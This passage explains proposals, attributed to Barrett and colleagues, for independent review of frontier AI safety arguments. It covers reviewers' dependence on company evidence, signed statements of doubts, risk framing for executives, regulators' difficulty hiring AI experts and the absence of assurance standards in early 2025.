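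Outside reviewers can reduce the doubt that comes from a company's wishful thinking or habits of thought. They reduce it less if they rely on the company for their evidence. For example, if the company's test software is faulty and the reviewers see only its output, the same fault can undermine both the original argument and the review.

Under this method, reviewers also sign a *sentencing statement* explaining why their judgement is valid, which doubts they explored, and what evidence would have disproved the claim. This gives someone who disagrees a specific place to start. The wording of the verdict also matters. Barrett and colleagues advise telling executives that there is a 10% chance of harm rather than a 90% chance of no harm, because the more comforting version can encourage risk-taking.

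Regulators may lack the staff for such reviews. Barrett and colleagues cite a workshop where UK regulators said they had difficulty recruiting AI experts, and a separate figure that fewer than 1% of new AI PhD graduates in the United States were choosing government work. Engineering standards for cars and aircraft set out how much checking each level of danger requires. Frontier AI had no such standard in early 2025, so each developer had to decide for itself how much doubt to accept before release.
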